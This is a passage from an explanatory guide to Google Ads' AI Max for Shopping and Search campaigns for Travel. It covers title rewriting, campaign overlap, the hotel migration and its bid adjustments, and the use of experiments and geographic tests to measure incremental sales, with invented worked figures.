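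Improvements to tracking can also mislead. In a question session on 26 May 2026, Ginny Marvin of Google recommended Google Tag Gateway, which sends a website's tracking through the advertiser's own server. Advertisers who adopted it saw 14% more conversions on average, according to TechWyse's *Google Ads Liaison Ginny Marvin Clarifies AI Max*. Some of the extra conversions were probably sales that the old tracking had missed. If the shop installs the tool just after turning on AI Max, it could credit AI Max with sales it was already making.

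### What the switch turns on

A shop can use AI Max's three features in a Shopping campaign in three ways: text customization alone, text customization with final URL expansion, or both of those with optimal format selection. According to Google's *AiMaxSetting*, a reference page for software developers, text customization is always on when a Shopping campaign uses AI Max, and optimal format selection depends on final URL expansion.

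| Set-up | Product titles | Page after the click | Type of ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Max off | Mainly the retailer's own | Product page | Shopping ad |
| AI Max on, final URL expansion off | Google may replace them | Product page | Shopping ad |
| AI Max on, final URL expansion on | Google may replace them | Product page or another relevant page | Shopping ad or text ad |

The first row includes the word "mainly" because Google already alters some ordinary Shopping ads. According to Google's help page on Shopping ads, it may add material from the retailer's pages, images and feed, including material created by its AI. A retailer that objects has to contact Google or its account manager, and Google typically takes three to five business days to act.

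When the shop turns on AI Max, it should check whether final URL expansion is also on. Eccel noticed that the settings screen also shows an estimate of the average gain in conversions from using text customization and final URL expansion together. That estimate is for search ads, so it is not a forecast for this shop's Shopping campaign.

Retailers keep their existing controls over products and bids. Google promised that they would keep their "bidding flexibility", but did not specify in its announcement whether this includes manual bids. Screenshots of the beta also show campaign-level brand exclusions, according to Search Engine Land's *AI Max spotted in Google Standard Shopping campaigns*.

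Google advises retailers to wait at least two weeks after the switch before making changes such as adding text guidelines, so that the campaign has time to adjust. This is reasonable if the guidelines are a matter of taste. But a retailer that must use certain wording by law or under a manufacturer's contract should either have its rules in place from the start or leave AI Max off for those products, because Google could otherwise write their titles freely for two weeks. AI Brief isn't available for Shopping campaigns yet.

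### Text customization

In Google's example of a rewritten title, a product listed as "Mens Shoe SKU 123" might appear as "Men's Waterproof Hiking Boot" when someone searches for hiking boots. TechWyse's *Google Ads Finally Shows Advertisers the Product Titles Its AI Rewrites* explains that the title in the feed doesn't change, and that Google uses the new one only when it predicts better results from it.

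This could be useful for the lounge set because a retailer can give a product only one title in its feed, but people want the set for different reasons. Google could emphasise the soft cotton to one shopper and the relaxed fit to another. The product, price and landing page would stay the same.

The main objection is that a title can be accurate and still be wrong for the brand. A manufacturer may require its trademark to come first, or a shop may avoid the word "pyjamas" because it wants people to wear its clothes outdoors. Google checks whether a title fits the product and reads naturally, but it can't check every agreement between a shop and its suppliers.

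In August 2026, Google was testing a report that shows retailers some of the AI-written titles next to the originals, with impressions, product clicks, click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click), cost and average cost per click. According to a note quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads AI-Created Product Titles Report Beta* (2026), the report includes only a sample of the titles, and only those with enough impressions. An embarrassing title that is rarely shown may therefore never appear in it.

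A higher click rate for Google's title doesn't prove that it's better than the shop's, because Google chooses when to use it. Suppose the shop's title gets 100 clicks from 10,000 impressions, a rate of 1%, and Google's gets 60 clicks from 2,000, a rate of 3%. Google may have used its title mostly for people who were already looking for something very like the lounge set, and the shop's title might have done well with them too. The columns listed for the report also don't include sales, so the shop can't tell from them whether the extra clicks were worth buying.

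The report is more useful as a source of ideas for the feed. If Google keeps adding "brushed cotton" to the title and shoppers keep clicking, the shop could add those words to the title in its feed.

In *AI Max is coming to Google Shopping*, the advertising software firm Smarter Ecommerce (smec) recommends trying text customization first of the three features, arguing that it has the best balance of benefit and risk and that its effects are the easiest to identify. The firm suggests starting with one category or one group of products with similar profit margins. The clothing shop could put its loungewear in a separate campaign and turn on AI Max only there.

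### Final URL expansion and text ads

Someone who asks about clothes for lounging may prefer a page with forty products, or a guide that compares cotton with bamboo, to a page for one grey set. The best argument for using final URL expansion is that it lets Google open the broader page or the guide. TechWyse, citing Google's help pages, reports that it also lets Shopping campaigns appear for more searches by people who are still doing research.

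A Shopping ad is a poor way to advertise a category page, because it shows one product at one price. Google can instead build a text ad from the feed and the page it has chosen. It then uses optimal format selection to choose between the two. For "grey cotton lounge set", Google might show a Shopping ad for the product, while for the broader question it might show a text ad for the whole loungewear range.

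This is also why the shop gets only Shopping ads if it turns off final URL expansion. The text ads exist to take people to these other pages, and with expansion off, every click has to open a product page from the feed.

A campaign without keywords can now produce text ads, even if the shop has never written a headline for it. The shop may need to revise its negative keywords. Some shops block words such as "best" or "how to" in Shopping campaigns to avoid people who aren't ready to buy, but final URL expansion is meant to reach those people.

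The shop should also expect fewer sales per click from text ads than from Shopping ads, unless the text ads bring in people with a strong interest in the range. Anyone who clicks on the Shopping ad has already seen the lounge set and its $160 price, but someone who clicks on a text ad may only see the price on the page and then leave, and the shop still pays for the click.

Final URL expansion can also weaken the control over products that Google promises to preserve. Suppose the shop bids high in a separate campaign for its most profitable loungewear. If a text ad from that campaign opens the full category page, the visitor may buy a discounted dressing gown that earns the shop almost nothing, even though the product settings haven't changed.

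The shop can see which pages Google's AI chose in the "Selected by" column of the landing pages report. It can also remove generated text that doesn't suit its business. If most of the new clicks go to weak pages, the shop can turn off final URL expansion and keep text customization.

### Overlap with other campaigns

Many retailers already run several campaigns that could show an ad for the question about lounging. In the clothing shop's account, the broad match keyword "loungewear" or a Performance Max campaign might match it. The shop's Search campaigns may also have AI Max without anyone having chosen it, because Google planned to start moving some older Search features to AI Max automatically in September 2026 (Adegbola, 2026, *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns*).

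If the Shopping campaign also starts showing ads for that search, it may only take sales from the other campaigns. The invented figures below illustrate how this could happen.

| Campaign | Before AI Max | After AI Max |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | $1,000 spent, 25 sales | $1,200 spent, 32 sales |
| Performance Max | $1,000 spent, 25 sales | $950 spent, 20 sales |
| Both together | $2,000 spent, 50 sales | $2,150 spent, 52 sales |

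The two campaigns together gained only two sales for an extra $150, or $75 each. At $160 per sale, that is $320 in extra revenue and a marginal ROAS (extra revenue divided by extra cost) of about 2.1. If the shop keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it earns $80 from those two sales and loses $70 on the change. You would miss this loss by looking only at the Shopping campaign, where AI Max seems to have brought seven more sales for $200, or about $29 each, which is less than the $40 the shop paid before.

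The shop should therefore add up the results of all the campaigns that could reach the same shoppers. These totals can still mislead if demand changes for another reason, such as a cold week, so the shop needs an experiment to get a reliable answer.

Smarter Ecommerce doubts that AI Max for Shopping will add much for retailers in this position. It thinks broad match and Performance Max have probably covered these searches already, and that Google is "simply increasing the overlap and redundancy" among its campaign types. It says that before retailers turn on final URL expansion, they should write down where the new visitors would land and which campaign would lose credit for them. It argues that a retailer that can't fit the answer on one page isn't ready.

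The firm has a commercial interest in raising this doubt, because it sells help with Google Ads and ends the article with an offer to review the reader's account. It gives no test results and admits that it doesn't yet know whether the change is good for retailers. Still, readers don't have to trust the firm to accept its main point, because Google's documentation confirms that these campaign types can reach many of the same searches.

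Google's *AI Max for Shopping campaigns* says that AI Max finds "complex, long-tail searches that standard Shopping campaigns miss" and so brings "immediate incremental reach". (Long-tail searches are specific ones that few people make.) Google also told retailers that 61% of shoppers used AI in the last holiday season and that 94% of those users found it valuable, according to *Etsy gains 36% in holiday sales, partly credited to Google AI Max* (Rijo, 2026). If more people describe what they need to an AI, fewer may search by product name.

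Google and Smarter Ecommerce could both be right, because they make different comparisons. Google compares AI Max with a standard Shopping campaign on its own, and AI Max plausibly reaches more searches than that. Smarter Ecommerce compares it with everything the retailer already runs. The second comparison is the one that matters to the retailer, which pays for all its campaigns. The figures on AI use don't settle the question, because they don't show how many of those people the retailer's current ads already reach.

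The shop's existing search terms reports give a rough idea of how much AI Max for Shopping could add. If they already contain many long, descriptive questions about loungewear, and the shop's ads appear for them at a reasonable cost, AI Max can add less. If nearly every search names a product or a brand, it can add more.

### AI Max for Shopping or Performance Max

A retailer that wants more automation could also move its products to Performance Max. The clearest difference is that Performance Max also places ads outside Search. Google still recommends it to retailers who want sales from several of its services. AI Max for Shopping is for retailers who mainly want to show ads on more searches and keep their current product and bid settings.

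Some retailers have tried to combine the two by running Performance Max with only a product feed, leaving out text, images and videos so that it behaves more like a Shopping campaign. Smarter Ecommerce argues that this limits a system designed to use all that material, and that results often stop improving. It also says Performance Max spends too much on low-margin products that attract easy clicks. These retailers now have a reason to reconsider a standard Shopping campaign, since AI Max would give it some of the automation they wanted without the other channels.

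In other respects the two are close. Performance Max is getting rewritten titles too, and its ads already qualify for Google's AI search.

An undecided shop can test Performance Max against standard Shopping before moving everything, using an experiment that Google offers, according to its *Retailer best practices for AI-powered Performance Max campaigns*. The shop should avoid running both for the same products without a plan, because that would recreate the overlap in the table above.

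### Which retailers have most to gain

Smarter Ecommerce calls AI Max for Shopping "a massive upgrade" for retailers who use only standard Shopping campaigns and exact match keywords. This is plausible even without test results, because these retailers have no other campaign that targets broader searches, so the new clicks are less likely to come from their other ads.

How much a campaign gains from AI Max also depends on its products. Someone buying bedding may ask for "best breathable bedding for hot sleepers" (TechWyse's example) without naming a brand or fabric. Shoppers may ask similar questions about furniture, clothes and outdoor equipment. A seller of printer cartridges has less to gain, because most of its customers know the model number, which an ordinary Shopping ad can already match.

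The clothing shop's decision depends on its other campaigns. If it has only the Shopping campaign and a short list of exact match keywords, it could improve the loungewear entries in its feed and turn on AI Max for that range. It could leave final URL expansion off at first and add it later if its category pages sell well. If it already has Performance Max and broad match campaigns for the same clothes, it has less reason to hurry and would probably gain more from improving its feed, which all its product ads can use.

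## Moving travel ads into Search campaigns

Retailers can leave AI Max for Shopping turned off, but many travel companies have less choice about Search campaigns for Travel, because Google is replacing their old campaigns. If a hotel does nothing, Google will move it to new campaigns and copy the old settings as closely as it can, but some settings have no exact equivalent. In the worst case, a hotel that sets its bids manually could end up bidding a seventh of what it used to for a guest who wants to stay a week.

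### The ads and the old campaigns

Travel companies can buy several kinds of ad on Google:

- Hotel booking links show the price of a room on the traveller's dates and lead to a page where the traveller can book it. They appear beside a particular hotel on Google Search and Maps, so the people who see them are usually close to booking.
- Travel Promotion Ads appear in Google's hotel listings and on Maps when someone searches for a destination, for example "hotels in New York", and may not have chosen a hotel yet.
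- Travel feeds in Search ads add prices, dates, ratings and pictures to an ordinary text ad.
- Things to do ads promote tours and other activities.

Google collectively calls booking links and hotels' Travel Promotion Ads "Hotel ads". According to Google's *Ad group options for Hotel Ads*, a booking link can also compete for a Travel Promotion Ad's place if Google predicts that it will do well there.

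Hotel ads had their own campaign type, Hotel campaigns. Google explains that a hotel first supplied a list of its properties, with their prices and landing pages, through an account called Hotel Center. The hotel then sorted the properties into hotel groups and set a base bid for each group, which it could raise or lower for long stays or for people searching on a phone. Accurate prices also helped in the auction, because Google counts price accuracy as part of an ad's quality.

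Hotels could once pay Google a commission on bookings instead of paying for clicks. Google closed this option to new campaigns in April 2024 and planned to end it for existing ones on 20 February 2025. Hotels now pay for every click, including those that don't lead to a booking.

Tours and activities had a different campaign type, which Google confusingly named Travel campaigns. These used a separate feed, which operators sorted into activity groups. According to Google's *About Travel campaigns for Things to do*, their only bidding method aimed for the highest conversion value at a target ROAS.

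Text ads ran in ordinary Search campaigns, which used keywords. If a hotel had linked its feed to Google Ads, Google automatically added prices and pictures to those ads unless the hotel opted out, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expands Travel Feeds in Search Ads*.

### What Search campaigns for Travel change

The new campaigns can carry all of these ads.

| | Hotel campaigns | Travel campaigns | Search campaigns for Travel |
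|---|---|---|---|
| What they advertise | Hotels | Tours and activities | Hotels, activities, events and car rentals |
| How to choose what to advertise | Hotel groups | Activity groups | Item groups |
| Keywords | No | No | For text ads and Travel Promotion Ads |
| Bidding | Manual or target ROAS | Target ROAS | The bidding methods of Search campaigns |
| Search terms report | Separate from text ads | Separate from text ads | Shared by all formats |

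An item group is a selection from the feed. A hotel company can filter its feed by city, region, country or hotel class, or pick individual hotels, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Travel Search Campaigns Expands For Things To Do & Events* (2026). An events company can also filter by venue or participant.

Magpie's *Google Things to Do* is the most detailed public guide to the new campaigns. Magpie supplies feeds for tour operators, so the guide covers activities, but much of it also applies to hotels. According to the guide, new items join an item group automatically if they fit the group's filters. If a hotel company has an item group for Portugal and adds a hotel in Porto to its feed, Google can start advertising the hotel straight away, so the company should keep it out of the group until it's ready for guests.

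In an ad group with both keywords and an item group, feed-based ads can appear on searches that don't match the keywords. If a hotel adds the exact match keyword "hotel near Lisbon airport", its Travel Promotion Ads can still appear on other searches that fit the feed, but the keyword's bid takes priority when someone makes that search. Magpie describes this as using keywords "for optimization, not restriction". To keep ads off a search, the hotel needs a negative keyword.

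*Google’s AI Max Positions Travel Ads for AI Overviews and AI Mode*, an article on the travel news site Skift, criticizes the change for requiring advertisers to give up "the keyword control paid search has run on for decades". This objection is fair for text ads, where a hotel used to choose its searches one by one. It's weaker for hotel ads, because Hotel campaigns never had keywords. A hotel that moves these ads into a Search campaign gains a way to bid more on particular searches and a report of what people searched for.

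Landing pages are also more predictable than in other AI Max campaigns. Google always takes the landing page for a booking link or Travel Promotion Ad from the feed, even with final URL expansion on, according to a Google help page found by Search Engine Roundtable. For these ads, final URL expansion only helps Google find suitable searches. URL exclusions don't change the destination either. If a hotel excludes its old spa page but the feed still links to it, travellers will land there until the hotel corrects the feed.

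According to Magpie, advertisers must turn on AI Max to run travel ads in a Search campaign, and must also turn on text customization if they want to add feed details to text ads.

### Which campaigns are moving, and when

In August 2026, Google announced on several help pages that "Travel campaigns" would start moving in the third quarter. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Travel Campaigns Migrating To Search Campaigns For Travel* (2026) quotes the notice. It covered only the campaign type with that name, which is for tours and activities, though a hotel could easily have thought its own campaigns were included. Luca Lattanzio of the booking-software firm CaptainBook told operators in *How to Create Search Campaigns for Travel* that automatic transfers would begin on 28 July.

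Hotel campaigns follow from the fourth quarter, according to a separate notice that Schwartz quotes. Hotels can find their exact dates in their email and account notifications. *Google prepara migração de anúncios hoteleiros até 2027* (2026), from the Brazilian trade site Hotelier News, gives 2027 as the end point. A hotel that hasn't received a date by December may still have time to prepare.

Magpie reports that Google has already moved activities campaigns automatically, and that operators kept the same feed and can still see their old results in Google Ads. At least for activities, this answers two of the three questions Google left open in April: whether it would move campaigns automatically and whether operators would have to rebuild their feeds. The answer to the third, about bidding, is less reassuring for hotels.

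Neither notice mentions Performance Max for travel goals, a version of Performance Max that can include hotel ads. Its users had a different deadline.

### Hotels without their own price feed

Until the end of September 2026, a hotel could run hotel ads without sending Google any prices. Google showed rates from third parties instead. This suited small hotels that had no Hotel Center account, although they couldn't change the rates in their ads.

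Google scheduled its third-party rates service for hotel ads to end on 30 September. Hotel campaigns that depended on those rates would then stop running. Performance Max campaigns would lose their booking links and Travel Promotion Ads but continue on Search, YouTube and other channels. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Third-Party Rates For Hotel Ads Feature Going Away On Sept. 30* (2026) reported the warning on 3 July, about three months before the cutoff.

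A hotel would soon notice that its Hotel campaign had stopped. The loss of hotel ads is harder to see in Performance Max, because the campaign still spends money and brings in clicks. An owner who sees fewer bookings in October could easily blame the season. Any hotel that never set up a price feed should check whether its hotel ads still appear.

To get them back, the hotel has to open a Hotel Center account or pay an integration partner to supply its prices. It then has to link the feed to Google Ads and recreate its campaigns. If it has access to Search campaigns for Travel, it makes sense to use those, since Google would soon move a new Hotel campaign into one anyway.

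### Before the transfer

The rest of this section uses an invented group of ten hotels in Lisbon and Porto as an example. The group spends $30,000 a month on Google ads: $5,000 on text ads for searches that include its name, $10,000 on text ads for general searches such as "hotel in Lisbon with a pool", and $15,000 on a Hotel campaign.

The group should first record the Hotel campaign's base bid for each hotel group, every bid adjustment, the budget, any target ROAS, and the countries and devices it targets. It should also save the campaign's results by hotel and by length of stay. Google keeps the old data, but the group will find a mistake sooner with a list to check against.

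The hotel can then wait for Google to move the campaign or move it itself. Waiting takes less work, but a hotel that moves early can choose a quiet month and correct problems before the busy season. In *Google to migrate Travel campaigns to Search campaigns for Travel*, Adegbola likewise suggests moving manually for companies that want to check performance before Google makes the switch.

For activities, Lattanzio recommended building the new campaign, checking that it worked, and then pausing the old one rather than deleting it. Google transferred only active campaigns, so pausing the old one prevented a duplicate. It's unclear from Google's hotel notice, as Schwartz quotes it, whether paused Hotel campaigns are also exempt, so the group should watch for duplicates after its transfer date.

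Running the old and new campaigns together for a month would show little about which is better. When two hotel campaigns target the same traffic, Google enters the one with the higher effective bid, according to Google's *Use bid adjustments for audience lists*. In Google's example, a $5 bid beats a $2 bid that the advertiser has doubled to $4. If Google applies the same rule to an old and a new campaign, the one with the higher bid will get most of the traffic, whichever is better.

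### Where "closest equivalent" can go wrong

Google promises to give each new campaign the "closest equivalent settings" to those of the old one. The biggest known difference is how the new campaigns handle long stays.

With manual bids, a Hotel campaign multiplies the bid by the number of nights. This is reasonable, since a guest who stays five nights spends about five times as much as a guest who stays one. Search campaigns for Travel don't do the multiplication, so the hotel has to replace it with a bid adjustment for the length of the booking. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Hotel Ads Length Of Booking Bid Adjustment Help Document*, gives Google's figures for a base bid of $2:

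| Length of stay | Old bid | New bid without an adjustment | Adjustment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nights | $4 | $2 | +100% |
| 3 nights | $6 | $2 | +200% |
| 5 nights | $10 | $2 | +400% |
| 10 nights | $20 | $2 | +900% |

If the hotel already had an adjustment for that length of stay, the formula is:

new adjustment = nights × (1 + old adjustment) − 1

Suppose the group had lowered its bids by 10% for three-night stays. The new adjustment is 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7, or +170%, which raises the $2 base bid to $5.40, the same as the old campaign's $2 × 0.9 × 3. If the group copied the old −10% instead, it would bid only $1.80 and probably lose most of these guests to competitors.

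Google doesn't say in its notice whether an automatic transfer fills in these adjustments, so the group should check them under "Timeframe" in the new campaign on the first day.

With a target ROAS, the group wouldn't need to do any of this. Google sets the bids itself and ignores every bid adjustment except one that turns a device off, according to Google's *Edit bid adjustments for hotel campaigns or ad groups*. But the group would have to record the full value of each booking. If it counts every booking as $100, Google can't tell a week's stay from a single night.

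It's unclear how long hotels can keep manual bids. Google's help page still has instructions for adjusting them in the new campaigns. But Magpie says the beta for activities requires automated bidding, and it expected manual bids to remain only until the general release, which was due in the second half of 2026. A hotel that relies on manual bids should prepare a target ROAS based on its past results.

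The group should also preview its item groups to check that all ten hotels are in the right ones, and check which ad formats are enabled. Migrated activity campaigns run only Travel Promotion Ads until the operator adds text ads.

### Which AI Max features to use

The group could keep the new campaign close to its old form for the first few weeks, then add features one at a time. For activities, Magpie lists search term matching among the tools operators can turn on after the move, which suggests that migrated campaigns start without it.

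Whether to use text ads is the bigger decision, because they also let Google write headlines and choose landing pages. In Travel Promotion Ads, the group can change titles and pictures only through the feed.

Brand inclusions work for text ads and Travel Promotion Ads but not for booking links, which Google targets entirely from the feed, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The help page describes only inclusions, but brand exclusions probably can't keep booking links off searches for the group's name either. The group should assume that some people who see its booking links were already looking for its hotels.

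There is little evidence yet on what the combination is worth. Magpie repeats Google's claim that advertisers who run the full range of travel formats see up to 20% more clicks per impression. That figure is a best case, measures clicks rather than bookings, and dates from May 2024, two years before Google announced the new campaigns.

### One budget or three

The group can keep its three budgets after the move by running separate Search campaigns for text ads and travel formats, or it can put them all in one campaign with an ad group for each format. According to Magpie, Google recommends the single campaign because AI Max can then shift money towards the formats that perform best. Budgets are set for each campaign, not each ad group, so the group can't reserve an amount for one format in a merged campaign.

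Sharing a budget can help when demand changes. In February, the group's hotel ads might spend only $9,000 of their $15,000 because few people are looking at its hotels, while its general text ads run out of money by mid-afternoon. With a shared budget, Google could spend the remaining $6,000 on general searches without the group having to notice the problem and move the money itself.

Google could move money towards bookings that would have happened without the ads. The invented figures below show how this could happen without showing up in the totals.

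| Ads | Three budgets | One budget |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the group's name | $5,000 spent, $100,000 in bookings | $8,000 spent, $120,000 in bookings |
| General searches | $10,000 spent, $40,000 in bookings | $4,000 spent, $20,000 in bookings |
| Hotel ads | $15,000 spent, $120,000 in bookings | $18,000 spent, $135,000 in bookings |
| Total | $30,000 spent, $260,000 in bookings | $30,000 spent, $275,000 in bookings |

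After the merger, reported bookings rise by $15,000 on the same spend, and ROAS rises from about 8.7 to 9.2. But suppose that 80% of the bookings from searches for the group's name would have come without an ad, and that every other booking depended on one. The ads then caused $180,000 of bookings before the merger ($20,000 + $40,000 + $120,000) and $179,000 after it ($24,000 + $20,000 + $135,000). The group also now reaches fewer people who have never heard of it.

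The assumption about hotel ads is generous because booking links also reach people who have already picked a hotel. If many of those people would have booked directly, the merged campaign looks even worse.

PPC Land similarly says that merging saves work but removes the separation that many advertisers use to limit spending on each format. This group could compromise by keeping searches for its name in a separate campaign with a fixed $5,000 budget and merging the other two. Google could still move money between general searches and hotel ads in February. The group should add its name to the merged campaign's brand exclusions, although booking links may still appear on searches for its name.

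It should leave its budgets as they are until it has seen how the transfer itself affects bookings.

### Reading the new reports

The new search terms report splits each search by ad format. If the group's text ads and Travel Promotion Ads both appear for "hotel in Porto with parking", the group can compare their cost and bookings in one place. A "Source" column shows whether Google matched the search through a keyword, the feed or a web page.

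Another report gives results for each hotel. Its totals won't always match the campaign's because when one ad shows three hotels, Google counts one impression for the campaign and one for each hotel, according to Google's *About item reporting for Travel ads*. If such an ad appears 1,000 times and gets 30 clicks, the campaign's click-through rate is 3%, but the three hotels together have 3,000 impressions and a rate of 1%. The group should therefore compare hotels with each other, not with the campaign.

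The way Google divides credit for bookings may also change. The new campaigns offer data-driven attribution, which can split credit for a booking among several ads, according to Google's *Search campaigns for travel*. Say a traveller clicks a text ad on Monday, then a booking link on Thursday, and books a room. Last-click attribution would credit the whole booking to the booking link, while data-driven attribution may give the text ad part of it. The text ads would then appear to perform better even though the group hadn't sold another room. The group should keep its old attribution method until it has compared the old and new campaigns, if its account allows this.

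Hotels can also check Google's figures against their own website data. Magpie describes a tracking variable that adds a short code to the landing page's address, such as "bl" for a paid booking link or "tpa" for a Travel Promotion Ad. Clicks on free booking links carry no code. If paid booking links bring 40 more bookings a month after the move but free links bring 35 fewer, the hotel is mostly paying for guests it used to get for free.

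## Testing whether AI Max brings extra sales

Google credits AI Max with a sale if the buyer clicked an ad that AI Max matched to the search, even if the buyer would have bought anyway. A hotel, for example, may pay for guests it used to get for free, and Google Ads will still credit those bookings to an ad. An incremental sale is one that would not have happened without AI Max. Advertisers can't identify incremental sales from a click report, because it doesn't show what buyers would have done if AI Max had been off.

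In the invented example below, an online retailer turns on AI Max in its main Search campaign.

| Where Google credits the sale | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and phrase match keywords | 600 | 420 |
| Performance Max | 250 | 170 |
| Campaign for the retailer's own name | 150 | 110 |
| AI Max | 0 | 400 |
| Total sales | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Total ad spend | $40,000 | $46,000 |

Google credits AI Max with 400 sales, but the account's total rose by only 100. The other 300 would probably have come through the retailer's existing keywords and campaigns anyway. If the AI Max clicks cost $12,000, the CPA appears to be $30, which is better than the $40 the retailer paid before. But total spend rose by $6,000, so the 100 extra sales cost $60 each.

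Even 100 may be too high, because some of those buyers might have clicked the retailer's free search result if they hadn't seen the ad, and demand may have risen that month anyway. If demand fell, the true gain could be more than 100.

Google's reports can also hide some of what AI Max does by labelling its traffic as exact or phrase match. PPC Land (2026) describes a December 2025 analysis that found some traffic labelled this way in accounts that use only those two keyword match types. An account's total sales and spend don't depend on these labels, so they are a better starting point.

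### The return on the extra spending

Whether the extra sales are worth buying depends on the retailer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after it has paid for the goods. Its profit after advertising is:

profit = margin × revenue − ad spend

If AI Max raises both revenue and ad spend, the change in profit is:

change in profit = margin × extra revenue − extra ad spend

This is positive when margin × extra revenue is greater than the extra ad spend. Dividing both sides by the margin and by the extra ad spend gives the break-even rule:

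extra revenue / extra ad spend > 1 / margin

The left side is the marginal ROAS. At a 25% margin, like the clothing shop's, it has to be above 4.

For example, a retailer might turn on AI Max and see its ad spend rise from $10,000 to $12,000 and its revenue rise from $50,000 to $55,000.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad spend | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 |
| Revenue | $50,000 | $55,000 | +$5,000 |
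| Average ROAS | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Profit at a 30% margin | $5,000 | $4,500 | −$500 |
| Profit at a 50% margin | $15,000 | $15,500 | +$500 |

The marginal ROAS is $5,000 / $2,000 = 2.5. A retailer with a 30% margin needs 3.33 to break even, so it loses money on the change. At a 50% margin it needs 2, so it makes money.

The loss is easy to miss because average ROAS falls only from 5.0 to 4.6, and the account as a whole still makes a profit. A target ROAS doesn't prevent the loss. If the retailer's target is 4.5, the campaign still meets it because its existing cheap sales raise the average.

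The margin should also allow for delivery, card fees and returns, which grow with the number of orders. If these costs take 12% of revenue, a 50% margin becomes 38%, the break-even point rises to 2.63, and the same change loses money. A retailer might accept a loss on the first order if AI Max brings in new customers who buy again, but it should check that they do.

### Google's one-click experiment

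To measure the extra revenue and spend, an advertiser needs to run ads with and without AI Max at the same time. Google has a built-in experiment for this in Search campaigns. Google's *About AI Max experiments* explains that the experiment divides an existing campaign's traffic and budget between a control arm with AI Max off and a trial arm with it on, instead of copying the campaign. Search Engine Land's *AI Max experiments arrive in Google Ads* describes an equal split of the budget. A cold week or a rival's sale affects both arms, so it shouldn't distort the comparison much.

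To set up the experiment, the advertiser opens the Experiments page, chooses "Campaign features and settings" and then "AI Max for Search campaigns", and selects a campaign and dates. The trial arm uses all three AI Max features by default, so if it loses money, the advertiser won't know which feature was responsible. The advertiser could test search term matching alone first by turning off text customization and final URL expansion. Google offers these choices during set-up only for experiments on a single campaign.

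Advertisers can now keep their brand and location controls on during a test, according to Ervin (2026), in *Make AI Max work for your business*. Any brand exclusions they add during set-up apply to both arms, so the comparison stays fair. But if those exclusions cover the company's own name and the campaign used to get sales from searches for it, both arms will lose those sales, so comparing either arm with the previous month would be misleading.

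Google also offers to apply AI Max automatically when the test ends if the results are "favorable", which the help page doesn't define. The advertiser should decline, because a test can show more sales and still show a loss.

Google doesn't allow the experiment in campaigns that have a shared budget, a bid strategy shared with other campaigns, another active experiment, or text customization already on. PPC Land's *Performance Planner gains one click apply to live Google Ads campaigns* (2026) points out that the automatic move to AI Max planned for 1 September included campaigns with text customization, so their owners may never have tested AI Max. Advertisers could turn off the features that rule a campaign out, let it settle for a few weeks and then start an experiment.

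The experiment counts sales only in the campaign it runs in. If the control arm has 200 sales and the trial arm has 240, AI Max seems to have added 40. But if 25 of those 40 buyers would otherwise have bought through the retailer's Performance Max ad, the real gain is 15. Performance Max sales would fall by 25, but they could easily vary that much from month to month, so the loss would be hard to detect.

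The experiment also counts only sales that Google credits to ads. A shopper in the control arm might see no ad, click the retailer's free result and buy, and that sale wouldn't count. If the same shopper were in the trial arm and clicked an ad before buying, the sale would count as a gain for AI Max.

A profitable result doesn't prove that AI Max is the best use of the extra money, because the retailer could instead have lowered its target ROAS and bought more clicks on its existing keywords. In August 2026, Ervin announced an A/B test of different budgets and return targets across several Search campaigns, to roll out in September. If that test shows a marginal ROAS of 3.5 without AI Max, spending the money on AI Max at 2.5 would be a mistake, even though it would be profitable at a 50% margin.

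### Shopping and travel campaigns

Retailers don't have a one-click test for AI Max for Shopping. Google's *Intra-campaign experiments*, a page for software developers, lists tests for AI Max and broad match in Search campaigns and for some features of Performance Max, but none for standard Shopping campaigns. The test in Google's *Set up Standard Shopping campaign vs. Performance Max experiments* doesn't measure the effect of AI Max.

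Starting with one category, as Smarter Ecommerce recommends, limits the cost of a mistake but doesn't provide a fair comparison. If the clothing shop turns on AI Max for loungewear and sales rise by 10% while sportswear stays flat, the weather could have caused the difference.

The shop could instead divide its loungewear at random into two campaigns and turn on AI Max in only one. This is better, but if AI Max shows the grey lounge set more often, some people may buy it instead of the blue one in the other campaign. Part of the measured gain would then be sales that moved between campaigns.

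Hotels can use the one-click experiment in an ordinary Search campaign with text ads. Booking links and Travel Promotion Ads are harder to test this way. Magpie reports that a Search campaign can show these ads only when AI Max is on. If so, a control arm without AI Max couldn't show them.

### A geographic test

A retailer or hotel can avoid many of these problems by turning on AI Max in some regions and leaving it off in others. It can then compare its total sales in the two groups of regions, including sales from other campaigns and free search results.

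The retailer first divides its regions into two groups with similar past sales and chooses at random which group gets AI Max. It then makes two copies of the campaign, with the same bids and the same budget per dollar of past sales, and limits each copy to one group. A hotel should divide the regions where its guests live, not the ones they travel to.

The invented results below show why the second group matters.

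| Weekly figures | AI Max regions | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue before | $50,000 | $48,000 |
| Revenue during the test | $57,000 | $50,400 |
| Ad spend before | $10,000 | $9,600 |
| Ad spend during the test | $12,300 | $10,080 |

Revenue and ad spend both rose by 5% in the regions where nothing had changed. With the same growth, the AI Max regions would have had $52,500 in revenue and $10,500 in spend. They had $57,000 and $12,300, so AI Max added about $4,500 in revenue for $1,800 in spend, a marginal ROAS of 2.5. A retailer with a 35% margin needs 2.86 to break even. Without the other regions for comparison, it would have attributed the full increase of $7,000 in revenue and $2,300 in spend to AI Max, calculated a marginal ROAS of about 3.0 and wrongly concluded that AI Max was profitable.

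People also travel between regions. If someone sees an ad in one region and buys in another, the sale counts for the wrong group and the measured effect usually shrinks. Google designs the areas in its own regional tests to keep this movement low, according to its *Set up Conversion Lift based on geography*. A retailer running its own test should keep a city and its suburbs in the same group.

A local event can still distort the result, especially when there are only a few regions. The retailer can gauge this risk by comparing the two groups' sales for several weeks before the test. If sales often drift apart by 5% when both groups have the same ads, the test can't reliably measure a 5% gain. The retailer can also swap the groups halfway through and see whether the gain moves to the group that now has AI Max.

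### What Conversion Lift measures

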